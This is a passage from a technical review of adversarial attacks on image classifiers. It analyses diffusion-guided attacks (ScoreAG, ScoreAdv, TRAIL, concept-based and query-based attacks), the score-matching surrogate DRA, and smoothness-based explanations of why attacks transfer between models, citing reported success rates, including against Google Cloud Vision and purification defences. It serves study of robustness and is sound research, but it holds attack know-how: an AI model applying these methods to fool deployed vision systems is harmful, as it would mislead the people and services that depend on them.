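Many photographs could have produced the same noised image, so the best possible output is the average arrow. This average is exactly the score of the noised images, because their density is a mixture with one component for each clean photograph, and the score of a mixture is the probability-weighted average of its components' scores, as it was for a mixture of classes. Training therefore needs no second derivatives, which DRA had to estimate with random vectors.

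Rearranging the average also gives the expected clean image:

$$\hat{x}_0 = x_\sigma + \sigma^2\, s(x_\sigma, \sigma)$$

In the Gaussian example, the second coordinate of class B has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Adding noise with σ = 0.1 raises the variance to 0.02, so if the noise moves a value to 0.3, the score there is (0.1 − 0.3)/0.02 = −10. The estimate of the clean value is 0.3 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.2, which is halfway between the noised value and the mean because the noise and the data have the same variance.

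The network learns the score at many noise levels, as Song and Ermon's did. In the first coordinate of the example, A's mean is 4 standard deviations from B's. Adding noise with σ = 2 reduces the distance to 1.8 standard deviations, so the training data include plenty of noised images of B near A's mean. But at that noise level, the network learns the score of a heavily blurred density. At the low noise levels that matter for a small change to a photograph, images of the target class remain as scarce near A's mean as before.

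To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and lowers σ in steps. In the deterministic version, each step from σ to a lower level σ′ is

$$x_{\sigma'} = x_\sigma + \sigma(\sigma - \sigma')\, s(x_\sigma, \sigma).$$

A single step to σ′ = 0 gives $\hat{x}_0$. Other versions add fresh noise along the way, as Langevin dynamics does. If the network receives the class label during training, it learns the class-conditional scores of noised images, so one network can cover all the classes.

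### Classifier guidance

A diffusion model trained without labels can still produce images of a chosen class. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, train a classifier on noised images and add its gradient to the score at every step:

$$s(x_\sigma, \sigma) + w\,\nabla \log p(c|x_\sigma)$$

When w = 1, this is the score of class c by Bayes' rule. A larger w favours images that the classifier assigns to c with more confidence, but reduces variety somewhat.

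The added term is the gradient that a targeted loss-maximising attack follows. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, remark that guided sampling therefore resembles a gradient-based adversarial attack on the classifier. They were concerned that guidance might improve results on common measures of image quality, including the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), by exploiting weaknesses that classifiers share, since these measures also rely on an image classifier. Their alternative trains one network both with and without labels and replaces the classifier gradient with the difference between its scores with and without the label. It traded variety for quality in much the same way as classifier guidance.

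Guided generation and an attack can use the same update with different labels. Combining the score for horse images with the classifier gradient for "horse" produces a more recognisable horse. Combining the same score with the gradient for "automobile" can produce a horse that the classifier labels an automobile.

### The density as a goal or as a constraint

Let y be the true class and t the target. An attack that uses the density as its goal climbs log p(x|t), as DRA tries to do. An attack that uses it as a constraint climbs

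$$\log p(x|y) + c\,\log p_f(t|x),$$

where $p_f$ is the probability that the attacked classifier assigns and c sets the strength of the attack. Here the density belongs to the original class, and only the classifier supplies the wrong label. Some attacks use the density of all natural images instead of p(x|y).

In the Gaussian example, A's score keeps the image from the constrained attack plausible as an image of A. With the best possible classifier and c = 1, the attack stops at (0, 0), where its objective peaks. This point is halfway between the means and on the decision boundary. The log density under A is 2.5 below its maximum there, and about 1 in 12 images of A is at least that unusual. An attack that follows only the classifier gradient crosses the boundary at a point where the log density under A is 11.6 below its maximum.

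ScoreAG, the method in Kollovieh and colleagues' paper, puts this into practice with a class-conditional diffusion model. At each step it follows

$$s_y(x_\sigma, \sigma) + a\,\nabla \log p_f(t|\hat{x}_0) - \frac{b}{2}\,\nabla \|x^* - \hat{x}_0\|^2,$$

where $x^*$ is an existing image and all gradients are with respect to $x_\sigma$. The weight a controls the attack, and b controls the pull toward the existing image. Different settings give three tasks.

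| Task | Score followed | Attack weight a | Similarity weight b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate a new adversarial example | True class | Positive | 0 |
| Transform an existing image into one | True class | Positive | Positive |
| Purify an image that may be adversarial | All natural images | 0 | Positive |

ScoreAG gives the classifier the estimate $\hat{x}_0$ because this classifier, unlike Dhariwal and Nichol's, was trained only on clean images. The exact attack term would use the classifier's average probability of t over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. Sampling those images at every step would be slow, so ScoreAG uses the single estimate. At high noise, that estimate is a blurred average of many different horses, and the classifier's output on it may be a poor guide to its output on any one of them.

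Kollovieh and colleagues tested generation on CIFAR-10. At a = 0, a classifier classified the generated images almost as accurately as real ones. At a = 0.125, its accuracy fell substantially while the FID stayed low. At a = 1, its accuracy was below that of random guessing, but the images had visibly deteriorated.

The transformation experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet and gave the attack full access to the classifier. ScoreAG reduced accuracy to 0% on all three datasets, raising *a* and trying again whenever an attempt failed. A targeted form of PGD with an adaptive step size also reached 0% on all three, with perturbations capped at 8/255. The results therefore show that a diffusion model can carry out an effective attack, but not that using one makes the attack stronger.

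ScoreAG appeared stronger on classifiers trained to resist small perturbations. One such network kept 68.04% accuracy under the adaptive targeted PGD attack and 45.33% under ScoreAG. Kollovieh and colleagues attribute the difference to ScoreAG's more comprehensive search of the images that preserve the original meaning. But the network was trained to resist changes within a fixed budget, and ScoreAG's changes may exceed that budget, which could explain its entire advantage.

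Purification restores the correct label by generating a natural image that resembles the input. If b is 0, the output is unrelated to the input and accuracy is the same as random guessing, while too large a b reproduces the adversarial perturbation. At the chosen setting, a CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labelled 93.93% of unaltered images and 91.34% of images attacked with adaptive PGD. These attacks did not account for the purifier, and Kollovieh and colleagues acknowledge that such defences are weaker against attacks that do.

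Purification also raised accuracy to 90.74% on ScoreAG's own adversarial examples, although a diffusion model had helped to keep those images natural. Purification replaces each adversarial example with a similar natural image, so most natural images similar to ScoreAG's examples must be classified correctly.

### Where the density and the victim's loss overlap

Adding log densities corresponds to multiplying densities, so an attack of this kind looks for images that two distributions both favour. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, take this view, which the first author and others had introduced in 2024:

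$$p_{\mathrm{adv}}(x) \propto p_{\mathrm{dis}}(x)\; p_{\mathrm{vic}}(x), \qquad p_{\mathrm{vic}}(x) \propto e^{-c\,L(x,t)}$$

The "distance" distribution $p_{\mathrm{dis}}$ puts more probability on images close to the original in some sense, and the "victim" distribution $p_{\mathrm{vic}}$ puts more on images that the classifier assigns to t. When L is the cross-entropy loss, $p_{\mathrm{vic}}$ is proportional to $p_f(t|x)^c$.

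Ordinary attacks fit the formula too. A squared-distance penalty makes $p_{\mathrm{dis}}$ a Gaussian around the original image, while a cap of ε on the change to each pixel makes it uniform inside the allowed box and zero outside. The gradient of a uniform density is zero, so only the victim model's loss moves the image until it reaches the edge of the box. Fitting a diffusion model to the original image makes $p_{\mathrm{dis}}$ sensitive to changes in meaning instead of pixel differences.

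Zhang and colleagues argue that $p_{\mathrm{dis}}$ and the victim distribution overlap little when $p_{\mathrm{dis}}$ surrounds a single image. The victim distribution of a robust classifier concentrates on images that look like the target class, and a photograph of a particular corgi doesn't look like that class. Samples from the product then fall where both densities are low, so they tend to lose the corgi or fail to fool the classifier. The remedy is to let $p_{\mathrm{dis}}$ cover many images of the same corgi in different poses and surroundings.

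A theorem supports part of this argument. Let $p_{\mathrm{dis}}(x) \propto e^{-\beta D(x,\mu)}$, where D is a distance from a centre μ and a smaller β means a wider spread. Then

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{vic}}\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{dis}}) = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{vic}}}[D] - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{dis}}}[D].$$

If images from the victim distribution are on average farther from the centre than images from the distance distribution, widening the distance distribution reduces $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{vic}}\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{dis}})$. The experiment estimated the divergence in the opposite order, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{dis}}\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{vic}})$. In every case, this was smaller for the whole concept than for one image. But it includes the average log density of $p_{\mathrm{dis}}$, which is lower for a broader distribution, so it can shrink even if the victim is no more likely to give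 the images the target label.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 26 animals and objects, each with 30 target classes. For each one, they generated extra pictures, fine-tuned a diffusion model on them, drew ten samples for each target and kept the best. ResNet-50, whose gradient guided the sampling, gave the target label to 97.82% of the selected images. The version built around a single image reached 59.23%.

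The attack transferred poorly to other models. They so rarely ranked the target label first that the paper counts a success whenever the label is in the top five, which would happen by chance 0.5% of the time. By this measure, success ranged from 3.97% to 11.54% on ordinary networks and from 3.72% to 6.41% on defended ones. For these figures, the selection rule favored the sample with the highest target probability on ResNet-50. When it instead favored the lowest probability among samples that ranked the target equally high, success on all eight models fell to between 0.77% and 3.85%. Both rules chose from images drawn with the same distance distribution, so transfer clearly depended on how strongly the image had been pushed toward the target class on ResNet-50.

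Zhang and colleagues use the small overlap to explain poor image quality and failed attacks on the victim, not failed transfer. But the formula also suggests why transfer might fail. The target class enters only through $p_{\mathrm{vic}}$, which comes from one classifier, so nothing in $p_{\mathrm{dis}}$ favours the features that other classifiers use to recognise the target.

In the Gaussian example, suppose the surrogate's log-odds for B are $4x_1 + 60x_2$, so that it relies on the second coordinate three times as heavily as the best classifier does. It is still right 97.4% of the time. With A's density as the constraint and c = 0.54, the objective peaks on this surrogate's boundary, at (−0.92, 0.06). The best classifier and the one that uses only $x_1$ still label that point A. Raising c to 10 moves the peak to (−0.66, 0.10), where the surrogate gives B a probability of 0.97, but the other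 two classifiers still label the point A. The surrogate's gradient shrinks as it becomes confident, so A's score keeps the image from moving further.

### Reaching models whose gradients are unavailable

*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) also uses the true class's density as a constraint. The attack starts from noise and samples with the true label, using classifier-free guidance. After each step, it moves the image a little along the surrogate's gradient for the target label. The strength of this move depends on the noise level, and the total change has no limit. The attack then repeats the whole sampling process, starting from noise adjusted to favour the target label.

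A user can give ScoreAdv a reference photograph. The method finds the regions that matter most to the classifier's output for the true label and blends a noised copy of them into the image at each step, so the parts that identify the object come from the photograph. The diffusion model has more freedom elsewhere.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ScoreAdv succeeded 97.6% of the time on that network and an average of 51.20% on nine others. AdvDiff, an earlier attack that adds adversarial guidance to a diffusion model, averaged 49.66%. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, ScoreAdv averaged 50.93% and AdvDiff 43.71%. The transfer rates presumably count any wrong label as a success, since PGD's average of 23.81% from ResNet-50 would be very high for a targeted attack. Both methods use a diffusion model, so the gap between them depends on how they guide it and does not measure how much the density contributes.

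Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a reason in *TRAIL* why the density should help attacks transfer. They rewrite a penalty λ‖δ‖ on the perturbation δ as minus the logarithm of $e^{-\lambda\|\delta\|}$, a distance distribution that depends only on the size of δ and not on what images look like. They argue that an attack with this penalty transfers only if the victim happens to share the surrogate's adversarial features, whereas a generative model should favour features of real images, which different classifiers are more likely to share. They draw on a theoretical result that perturbations transfer well when they combine many robust features.

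TRAIL also argues that an unmodified diffusion model is not quite the right prior, because it has learned natural images and not adversarial ones. TRAIL therefore retrains the model for each photograph. It uses Stable Diffusion, which compresses an image into a smaller list of numbers, called a latent, and learns the score of latents instead of pixels. For 100 iterations, TRAIL adjusts the model's weights so that its output fools the surrogate and stays close to the photograph in mean squared distance. It then adds 8 of 80 steps of noise to the photograph's latent and removes the noise with the adapted model, guided by the same two losses.

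This retraining complicates the argument for a generative prior, because the surrogate's loss now shapes the prior too. TRAIL still transferred better than DiffAttack, which perturbs the latent but leaves the diffusion model's weights unchanged. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, seven other networks mislabelled an average of 75.1% of TRAIL's images and 67.3% of DiffAttack's. However, TRAIL's advantage could come from a larger or better-placed change to the photograph rather than from a more natural distribution.

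TRAIL also succeeded 77.4% of the time against DiffPure, a defence that purifies images with a diffusion model. SAE, a simple attack that shifts colours, succeeded 55.3% of the time against DiffPure but only 10.9% to 26.5% of the time against the nine other defences tested, so DiffPure itself probably caused many of the errors counted as successful attacks.

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses no surrogate. "Score" in the title has its older meaning, the probabilities that the victim returns. The attack inverts the last 5 of 20 denoising steps to make a photograph's latent noisier, then denoises it again with a prompt that names the original class. Before the first denoising step and after each one, it queries the victim on slightly altered versions and uses the outputs to change the latent. The density is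 again a constraint, and the victim's probabilities guide the changes that cause the error.

With up to 720 queries per image, the strongest basic version reduced the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet models from 89.4% to 12.1%. The best transfer-based attack in the comparison, APA-GC, reduced it to 17.7%. The FID was 59.6 for the query attack and 72.0 for APA-GC, compared with 57.8 for the unaltered photographs. The comparison favours the query attack in one respect, because that attack adapts each image to the model being attacked.

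An optional addition to this attack steers each denoising step toward the wrong class to which the victim model currently assigns the highest probability. The steering term is the diffusion model's score for that class minus its score without a class label, so it points in the direction that increases the image's density under that class relative to its density among images in general. This addition comes closest to using the density as a goal. Chen and colleagues cite DRA as part of the motivation.

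They also tested the parts separately, with up to 60 queries for each update of the latent.

| Parts in use | ResNet-50 accuracy | ViT-B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Steering toward the competing class | 85.2% | 88.8% |
| Adjusting the prompt to fool the victim | 67.9% | 76.7% |
| Changing the latent to fool the victim | 20.8% | 24.0% |
| Changing the latent and steering | 14.2% | 17.3% |

Steering toward a real class fooled few models by itself. A small adjustment to the prompt's numerical representation, chosen only to raise the victim model's probability of a wrong label, was more effective. However, the experiment is not a clean test of distribution matching, because the prompt for the original class still had a weight of 2.5, compared with 1.5 for the competing class, and the steering applied only to the last quarter of denoising.

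The same paper isolates the opposing pulls in a toy experiment, using a mixture of three Gaussians, whose scores are known exactly, and a small neural network as the victim. Changes based on the victim's probabilities fooled it in only 10% of runs, because each denoising step drew the point back toward its original class. Adding the pull toward the competing class raised this to 100%. On photographs, adding this pull helped much less and raised the FID by 2.1 to 9.3 points, depending on the version and the strength of the pull.

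### Different limits and different counts

These success rates are not comparable with those of attacks capped at ε = 16/255, because the attacks limit the change to the image in different ways and the studies differ in what they count as success.

| Attack | Density followed | Limit on the change | What the main test counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreAG (transformation) | True class | Penalty on squared distance | Accuracy of a model whose gradients the attack uses |
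| Zhang and colleagues | One object in many settings | Stay typical of the object | Target label first on the surrogate, in the top five elsewhere |
| ScoreAdv | True class | None | Success on the surrogate and on other models |
| TRAIL | Natural images, adapted to one photograph | Penalty on squared distance | Any wrong label on other models |
| Chen and colleagues | Original class, optionally with a pull toward a competitor | 0.1 per latent value at each update | Accuracy of a model that the attack queries |

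A large enough gain in the victim's loss can outweigh a penalty but not a cap. In one ScoreAG example, the attack removes a small fish from a photograph of a tiger shark, and the classifier changes its label to hammerhead. Some colour values change by 188 levels, almost twelve times the usual cap of 16. The root-mean-square change over the whole image is only about 11 levels, less than an attack within that cap can produce. The attack therefore makes large changes concentrated in one place, which a per-value cap would forbid.

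Limiting the change in latent values does not limit the change in pixels either. The average pixel error that Chen and colleagues report for their strongest basic version corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 17 levels. That is more than a cap of 16 would allow even if every pixel value changed by the full amount, though some of the error probably comes from compressing and reconstructing the photograph. Their limit also applies separately to each update. When they used the same number of queries on a single limited change, ResNet-50's accuracy was 34.5% instead of 21.8%.

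When ScoreAdv runs without a reference photograph, it has no original image to measure a change against. Its images then count as adversarial only if they show the class in the prompt, and people have to judge whether they do.

The starting points also differ. TRAIL's success rates include photographs that the victim mislabels without any attack, which make up 3.8% of the test set for one victim and 19.9% for another. In the Score Matching-Based Attack's test, the surrogate had classified every original image correctly. Counting any wrong label as a success raises the success rate further, as does choosing the best of ten samples.

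The table of results lists ScoreAdv's 51.20% beside PGD's 23.81%, but the gap combines the effect of using a diffusion model with the effect of removing the per-value cap. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to clip the diffusion attack's images to PGD's budget. Such a comparison is feasible, since Kollovieh and colleagues mention one attack, Diff-PGD (2023), that combines a diffusion model with a per-value cap.

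## Do these attacks transfer because they follow the data distribution?

The Distribution-Relevant Attack (DRA) allows a cleaner test of this question than the diffusion attacks do, because it runs ordinary PGD under the usual cap of 16/255 and changes only the surrogate's weights. Any gain over PGD must therefore come from the retraining. Zhu and colleagues explain the gain with an argument that has four premises:

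1. Different models agree on images that are typical of a class.
2. They fail on images that lie outside the distribution of every class.
3. The retrained surrogate's gradient approximates the class-conditional score.
4. A small step along that gradient changes the image's distribution enough to affect its label.

If all four are true, an untargeted attack transfers because it moves the image out of the region where models recognise its class, and a targeted attack transfers because it moves the image into a region where every model gives the target label. But an attack can also transfer well for other reasons, so high success rates alone do not confirm the argument.

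### How well DRA transferred

The table gives the success rates that Zhu and colleagues published in 2022, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all the original surrogates classified correctly, and they averaged the targeted rates over ten target classes.

| Attack | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted PGD | 53.00% | 55.62% | 20.86% | 3.82% |
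| Best other untargeted attack in the comparison | 83.56% | 88.40% | 54.60% | 18.82% |
| Untargeted DRA | 98.26% | 99.56% | 95.56% | 58.46% |
| Targeted PGD | 1.42% | 2.68% | 0.60% | not reported |
| Targeted Logit attack | 70.77% | 57.78% | 15.50% | not reported |
| TTP, one generator per class | 81.11% | 83.68% | 46.47% | not reported |
| Targeted DRA | 87.80% | 94.23% | 75.93% | not reported |

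DRA's lead over TTP, Naseer and colleagues' generator attack, is much larger with VGG-19 as the surrogate. In that setting, DenseNet-121 assigned the target label to 85.65% of DRA's images and 46.58% of TTP's. Adding other techniques to DRA made little difference, so almost all of the gain comes from the retrained weights. Random resizing and padding raised DRA's untargeted success on Inception-v3 from 95.56% to 96.80%, and momentum lowered it to 94.06%.

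DRA also worked on a commercial system, Google Cloud Vision, which returns a list of labels for each image. Zhu and colleagues used 500 photographs that the service had labelled correctly. An untargeted attack counted as successful if the true class was missing from the list, and a targeted attack if the target class appeared anywhere in it. DRA succeeded in 86.6% of untargeted attacks, compared with 50.6% for PGD, and in 48.6% of targeted attacks, compared with 8.2% for PGD. The targeted criterion is looser than requiring the target label to come first, but both methods were judged by it.

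### Agreement on typical images, failure on unusual ones

Models trained on the same labelled photographs are usually right about new photographs of the same kind, so they must agree on most of them. If two networks each label 76% of photographs correctly, they must give the same correct label to at least 52%. This supports the first premise for real photographs of corn. But DRA's targeted images are photographs of other things, such as tree frogs, with small changes to the pixels, and models that agree on real corn may not agree on these.

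Zhu and colleagues suggest that the perturbation contains enough features of the target class to dominate the classification, while the original features act like noise. That may be right, but it requires more than the premise does, because different models would also have to respond in the same way to traces of corn in a picture of something else. Two models can be equally accurate on photographs of corn and still respond differently to such traces, as in the Gaussian example, where the two classifiers differed in a similar way.

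For the untargeted attack, the argument relies on the common assumption that models struggle with data unlike their training data. However, a classifier can still label an unusual image correctly. The Intrinsic Adversarial Attack started from the observation that adding a little random noise to some photographs makes several models misclassify them. The noise makes every photograph less like a clean one, but the models misclassify only some of them.

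PGD can also produce images that are unlikely under the data distribution. In the Gaussian example, the classifier gradient led to a point with very low density under both classes, but the classifier that used only the first coordinate still labelled it correctly. Leaving the distribution is therefore not enough for transfer. The image also has to lose the features that different models use to recognise its class. Zhu and colleagues' pictures give some support for this, since DRA's untargeted perturbations concentrate on the object in the photograph while PGD's look irregular.

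### Whether the retrained gradient follows the score

An accurate classifier cannot match the score exactly, and with ReLU activations the matching loss can reward the wrong changes. Zhu and colleagues have no independent estimate of the score to compare with the surrogate's gradient, so their evidence for the third premise is indirect.

Zhu and colleagues varied λ, the weight of the matching loss during retraining. Positive values improved transfer, though very large ones improved it less, and negative values made it drop sharply. They conclude that transfer improves as the surrogate's gradient gets closer to the score. But one term of the matching loss is the average squared length of that gradient, so a positive λ also penalises steep gradients and a negative λ rewards them. The results could look much the same if transfer depended only on how steep the gradient is.

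Zhu and colleagues also measured the correlation between perturbations made for the same photograph on different surrogates. For PGD, it was around zero, even between ResNet-50 and ResNet-152. DRA's perturbations were more correlated, as expected if every retrained surrogate approximates the same score. However, the correlation would also rise if retraining only removed what was specific to each network.

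A correlation near zero does not rule out transfer either, since PGD images made on ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 61.26% of the time. A weak correlation can be enough because 16 levels is a large budget. Suppose that moving each value by half a level in the victim model's most sensitive direction would change its label. If the model's loss is roughly linear, a 16-level perturbation with a correlation of only 1/32 to that direction has the same effect.

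Retraining also made the surrogate less accurate. To show that transfer does not depend on accuracy, Zhu and colleagues compared DRA's ResNet-50 with three other ResNet-50s that had also been trained further. AugMix and Fast AutoAugment train on altered photographs. MEAL V2 uses distillation, in which a network learns to copy the outputs of other networks.

| ResNet-50 surrogate | Accuracy | Untargeted success on VGG-19 | Untargeted success on Inception-v3 |
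|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.13% | 53.00% | 20.86% |
| AugMix | 77.53% | 55.90% | 27.72% |
| Fast AutoAugment | 77.60% | 50.18% | 16.48% |
| MEAL V2 | 80.67% | 42.40% | 19.38% |
| DRA | 61.06% | 98.26% | 95.56% |

These controls show that further training alone does not produce DRA's gain. But none of the three methods penalises the gradient, so the comparison leaves open whether a simple gradient penalty would work as well as score matching.

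### Whether a small change moves the image far enough

Zhu and colleagues test the fourth premise with a detector of out-of-distribution images, the energy score. It is computed from a classifier's logits:

$$\log \sum_k \exp f_k(x)$$

A low detector score marks an image as out of distribution. Untargeted DRA images scored lower than clean photographs, and the detector separated them from clean photographs better than it separated PGD images.

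The energy score is, up to a constant, the log density of a joint energy-based model. In an ordinary classifier, this density need not follow the density of real images. In the Gaussian example, the network that outputs 0 for A and $4x_1 + 20x_2$ for B has an energy score of 0.00005 at A's mean, the most typical image of A, and 0.69 at (−1.90, 0.38), where the classifier-gradient attack reaches the boundary. The detector would therefore rate the adversarial image as more typical than A's mean.

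The score also falls whenever an attack lowers the largest logit without raising another as high. If one logit is 15 and the other 999 are 0, the energy score is 15.0. If the attack lowers the true logit to 5 and raises a wrong one to 8, the score falls to 8.3. That could happen even if the image had not become less likely among real photographs. DRA's low energy scores therefore show that it changes a classifier's logits more than PGD does, which is weaker evidence than a measured fall in density.

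The evidence for targeted attacks is visual. The picture of a tree frog acquiring features of corn uses a perturbation limit of 32/255, twice the limit in the experiments, and the perturbations that start from a plain grey image have no limit. These pictures show that the gradient contains information about the target class, but not that a change of 16 levels moves a photograph into the target's distribution. The earlier comparison of distances suggests that such a change cannot come close. Zhang and colleagues, who attack with many pictures of one object, also argue that the images near a single photograph hardly overlap with those that a robust classifier assigns to another class.

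A weaker premise avoids this difficulty. The image doesn't have to reach the target class's distribution if moving it partway already affects most models in the same way. But the explanation of transfer then depends on which features the models share, and models can share features without following the data distribution.

### Slightly robust surrogates

Adversarial training makes a network more robust by training it on adversarial examples within a chosen radius of the original images. The robust models that Zhu and colleagues attacked were ResNet-50s trained with very small radii. Two had a radius of 0.05 or 0.1 in straight-line distance, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The attack's limit was 16 levels per value on the 0–255 scale, and a perturbation that changes every value by that much has a length of about 24, more than 240 times the larger radius. The other two models had per-value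 radii of 0.5 and 1, presumably also on the 0–255 scale, so the attack's limit was at least 16 times as large.

Even this little robustness stopped most PGD attacks. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, untargeted PGD succeeded 24.38% of the time on the victim with radius 0.05 and 2.88% on the victim with a per-value radius of 1. DRA succeeded 98.70% and 63.16% of the time on the same victims. Its perturbations evidently change features that a slightly robust network still uses. These results provide little evidence about strongly robust networks.

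Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, used slightly robust networks as surrogates. They used existing adversarially trained ResNet-50s to attack 1,000 ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes, each with a different target class. The attack ran for 300 steps and combined momentum, random image transformations and a blurred gradient. It transferred best to convolutional networks when the surrogate had been trained against perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 0.1. Spread evenly over the image, a perturbation of that length changes each color value by less than a tenth of one of its 256 levels.

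The table sets their targeted results beside DRA's, all at 16/255 from a ResNet-50 surrogate.

| Surrogate and attack | VGG | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, cross-entropy | 9.6% | 40.5% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Radius 0.1, cross-entropy | 59.4% | 78.8% | 50.8% | 8.6% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary, logit loss | 40.0% | 77.9% | 43.6% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Radius 0.1, logit loss | 78.8% | 84.0% | 73.1% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
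| Radius 1, logit loss | 62.4% | 67.0% | 55.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |
| DRA with plain PGD | 87.8% | 94.2% | 75.9% | not reported | not reported |

Slightly robust surrogates come close to DRA against Inception-v3 without using score matching. DRA does better against DenseNet-121, using plain PGD and no transformations. But the two studies used different photographs, targets and VGG victims (VGG-16 for Springer and colleagues, VGG-19 for Zhu and colleagues). Such differences can change the results considerably. The Logit attack, run on an ordinary ResNet-50, succeeded against DenseNet-121 57.78% of the time in Zhu and colleagues' test and 77.9% in Springer and colleagues'. Zhu and colleagues did not include a slightly robust surrogate in their comparisons.

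Springer and colleagues attribute the transfer to features that networks share. They made adversarial examples that change the activations in a surrogate's second-to-last layer, then checked whether a victim's features changed correspondingly. These changes transferred well from slightly robust surrogates but poorly from ordinary ones. Transfer fell again when the surrogate was too robust. They suggest that very robust networks ignore the fragile features on which ordinary victims still rely. When the victims were also adversarially trained, with a perturbation radius of 3, success kept rising as the surrogate became more robust.

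The Gaussian example shows how robust training can improve transfer without estimating a density. The most accurate linear classifier weights the second coordinate five times as heavily as the first, because each class varies so little in it. Suppose an adversary can shift every image by 0.1, which is one standard deviation in the second coordinate but only a tenth of one in the first. The linear classifier with the lowest error under these shifts weights the second coordinate only 1.2 times as heavily as the first. Its accuracy on unshifted images is 98.2%, compared with 98.7% for the most accurate classifier.

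An attack that starts at A's mean and follows this robust classifier's gradient reaches $x_1 = 0$ after 3.1 units instead of 10.2. The classifier that uses only $x_1$ changes its label there, so the attack transfers much sooner. Signed steps would remove this difference, because they turn both gradients into (1, 1). But the attack arrives at (0, 2.3), which is 22 standard deviations from B's mean in the second coordinate. The image fools both classifiers at a point where real images of B practically never occur. An attack can therefore transfer well, even as a targeted attack, without entering the target's distribution.

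### Smoothness and gradient similarity

Two properties of the models could explain why slightly robust surrogates work. One is smoothness, meaning how slowly a model's loss gradient changes as the image moves. The other is gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients of the surrogate and the victim. *TRS* (Yang and others, 2021) derives its lower bound on transfer from both.

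The core of the proof is short. Let $u_F$ and $u_G$ be the gradients of surrogate and victim, each scaled to length 1, and let S be their cosine. The distance between them is $\sqrt{2-2S}$, so for any perturbation δ of length at most ε,

$$\delta \cdot u_G \;\ge\; \delta \cdot u_F - \varepsilon\sqrt{2-2S}.$$

The left side measures how far the perturbation moves in the direction that raises the victim's loss fastest. If the perturbation moves far enough in the surrogate's direction and the two directions are similar, it must also move some way in the victim's direction. This distance predicts the change in loss only while the loss is nearly linear. If each model's gradient changes at a rate of at most β, the linear estimate is off by at most βε²/2, so the guarantee is stronger for smoother models.

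The theorem's guarantee is weak in practice. For a perturbation along the surrogate's gradient, the left side equals εS, which is positive for any S above 0, but the right side is positive only when S is above 0.5. The theorem also uses the lowest similarity over all images. PGD perturbations from ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 were almost uncorrelated but still transferred most of the time, so such a bound cannot explain most of the untargeted transfer that Zhu and colleagues measured.

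Smoothness does not increase transfer by itself, but it makes gradient similarity more important. *TRS* also proves an upper bound on transfer, which is low for smooth models with perpendicular gradients. Without smoothness, two models can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere and still have decision boundaries that run close together.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, use smoothness and gradient similarity to explain why a little adversarial training of the surrogate improves transfer but a lot reduces it. They measured smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, averaged over images. As the training radius grew, surrogates quickly became smoother, while their gradients slowly became less similar to those of the victims. At small radii, the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity. At larger radii, transfer gets worse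 because the surrogate is already smooth and similarity keeps falling.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues attribute the loss of similarity to a shift in the training data, since adversarial examples are not ordinary photographs. To test this, they trained surrogates with four common methods that alter images or labels, such as CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. All four methods reduced gradient similarity on CIFAR-10, and three did so on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Attacks made on most of these surrogates also transferred worse than attacks made on ordinary ones. This could explain why the augmented surrogates in Zhu and colleagues' controls did so little to improve transfer.

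They then trained surrogates with penalties that make a model smoother but leave the data unchanged. One penalty adds the length of the loss gradient to the training loss, and another adds the size of the Jacobian, the matrix of all the logit gradients. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) instead searches for weights where small changes barely raise the loss. The table gives targeted success on ImageNette at 16/255, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

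| Surrogate training | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.6% | 60.3% | 19.5% |
| CutMix, strongest setting | 2.3% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Adversarial training | 84.7% | 94.1% | 88.3% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 84.5% | 98.2% | 86.9% |
| Jacobian penalty | 82.5% | 98.1% | 79.5% |
| SAM | 76.0% | 92.1% | 52.4% |
| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 88.7% | 99.3% | 83.1% |

Reaching a target class is much easier with ten classes than with 1,000, so these rates can't be compared with DRA's on ImageNet. But they show that a penalty on the gradient alone can produce gains as large as DRA's.

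The CIFAR-10 results are easier to compare because both teams used a ResNet-18 surrogate and untargeted PGD at 4/255. DRA raised the attack's success rate on VGG-19 from 43.49% to 61.97%. The Jacobian penalty raised the rate on VGG-16 from 42.3% to 65.8% in Zhang, Hu and colleagues' test. The victim models and training set-ups differ, but the baselines are nearly equal and the penalty's gain is slightly larger.

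Smoothness does not fully determine transfer either. On CIFAR-10, SAM beat the loss-gradient penalty in 23 of 24 comparisons, although its surrogates were less smooth. On ImageNette, the penalty won 21 of 24. Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude that gradient similarity must account for the rest. But an attacker cannot measure similarity to an unknown victim, so this part of the explanation is easier to apply after an attack than before it.

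### Which explanation fits DRA better

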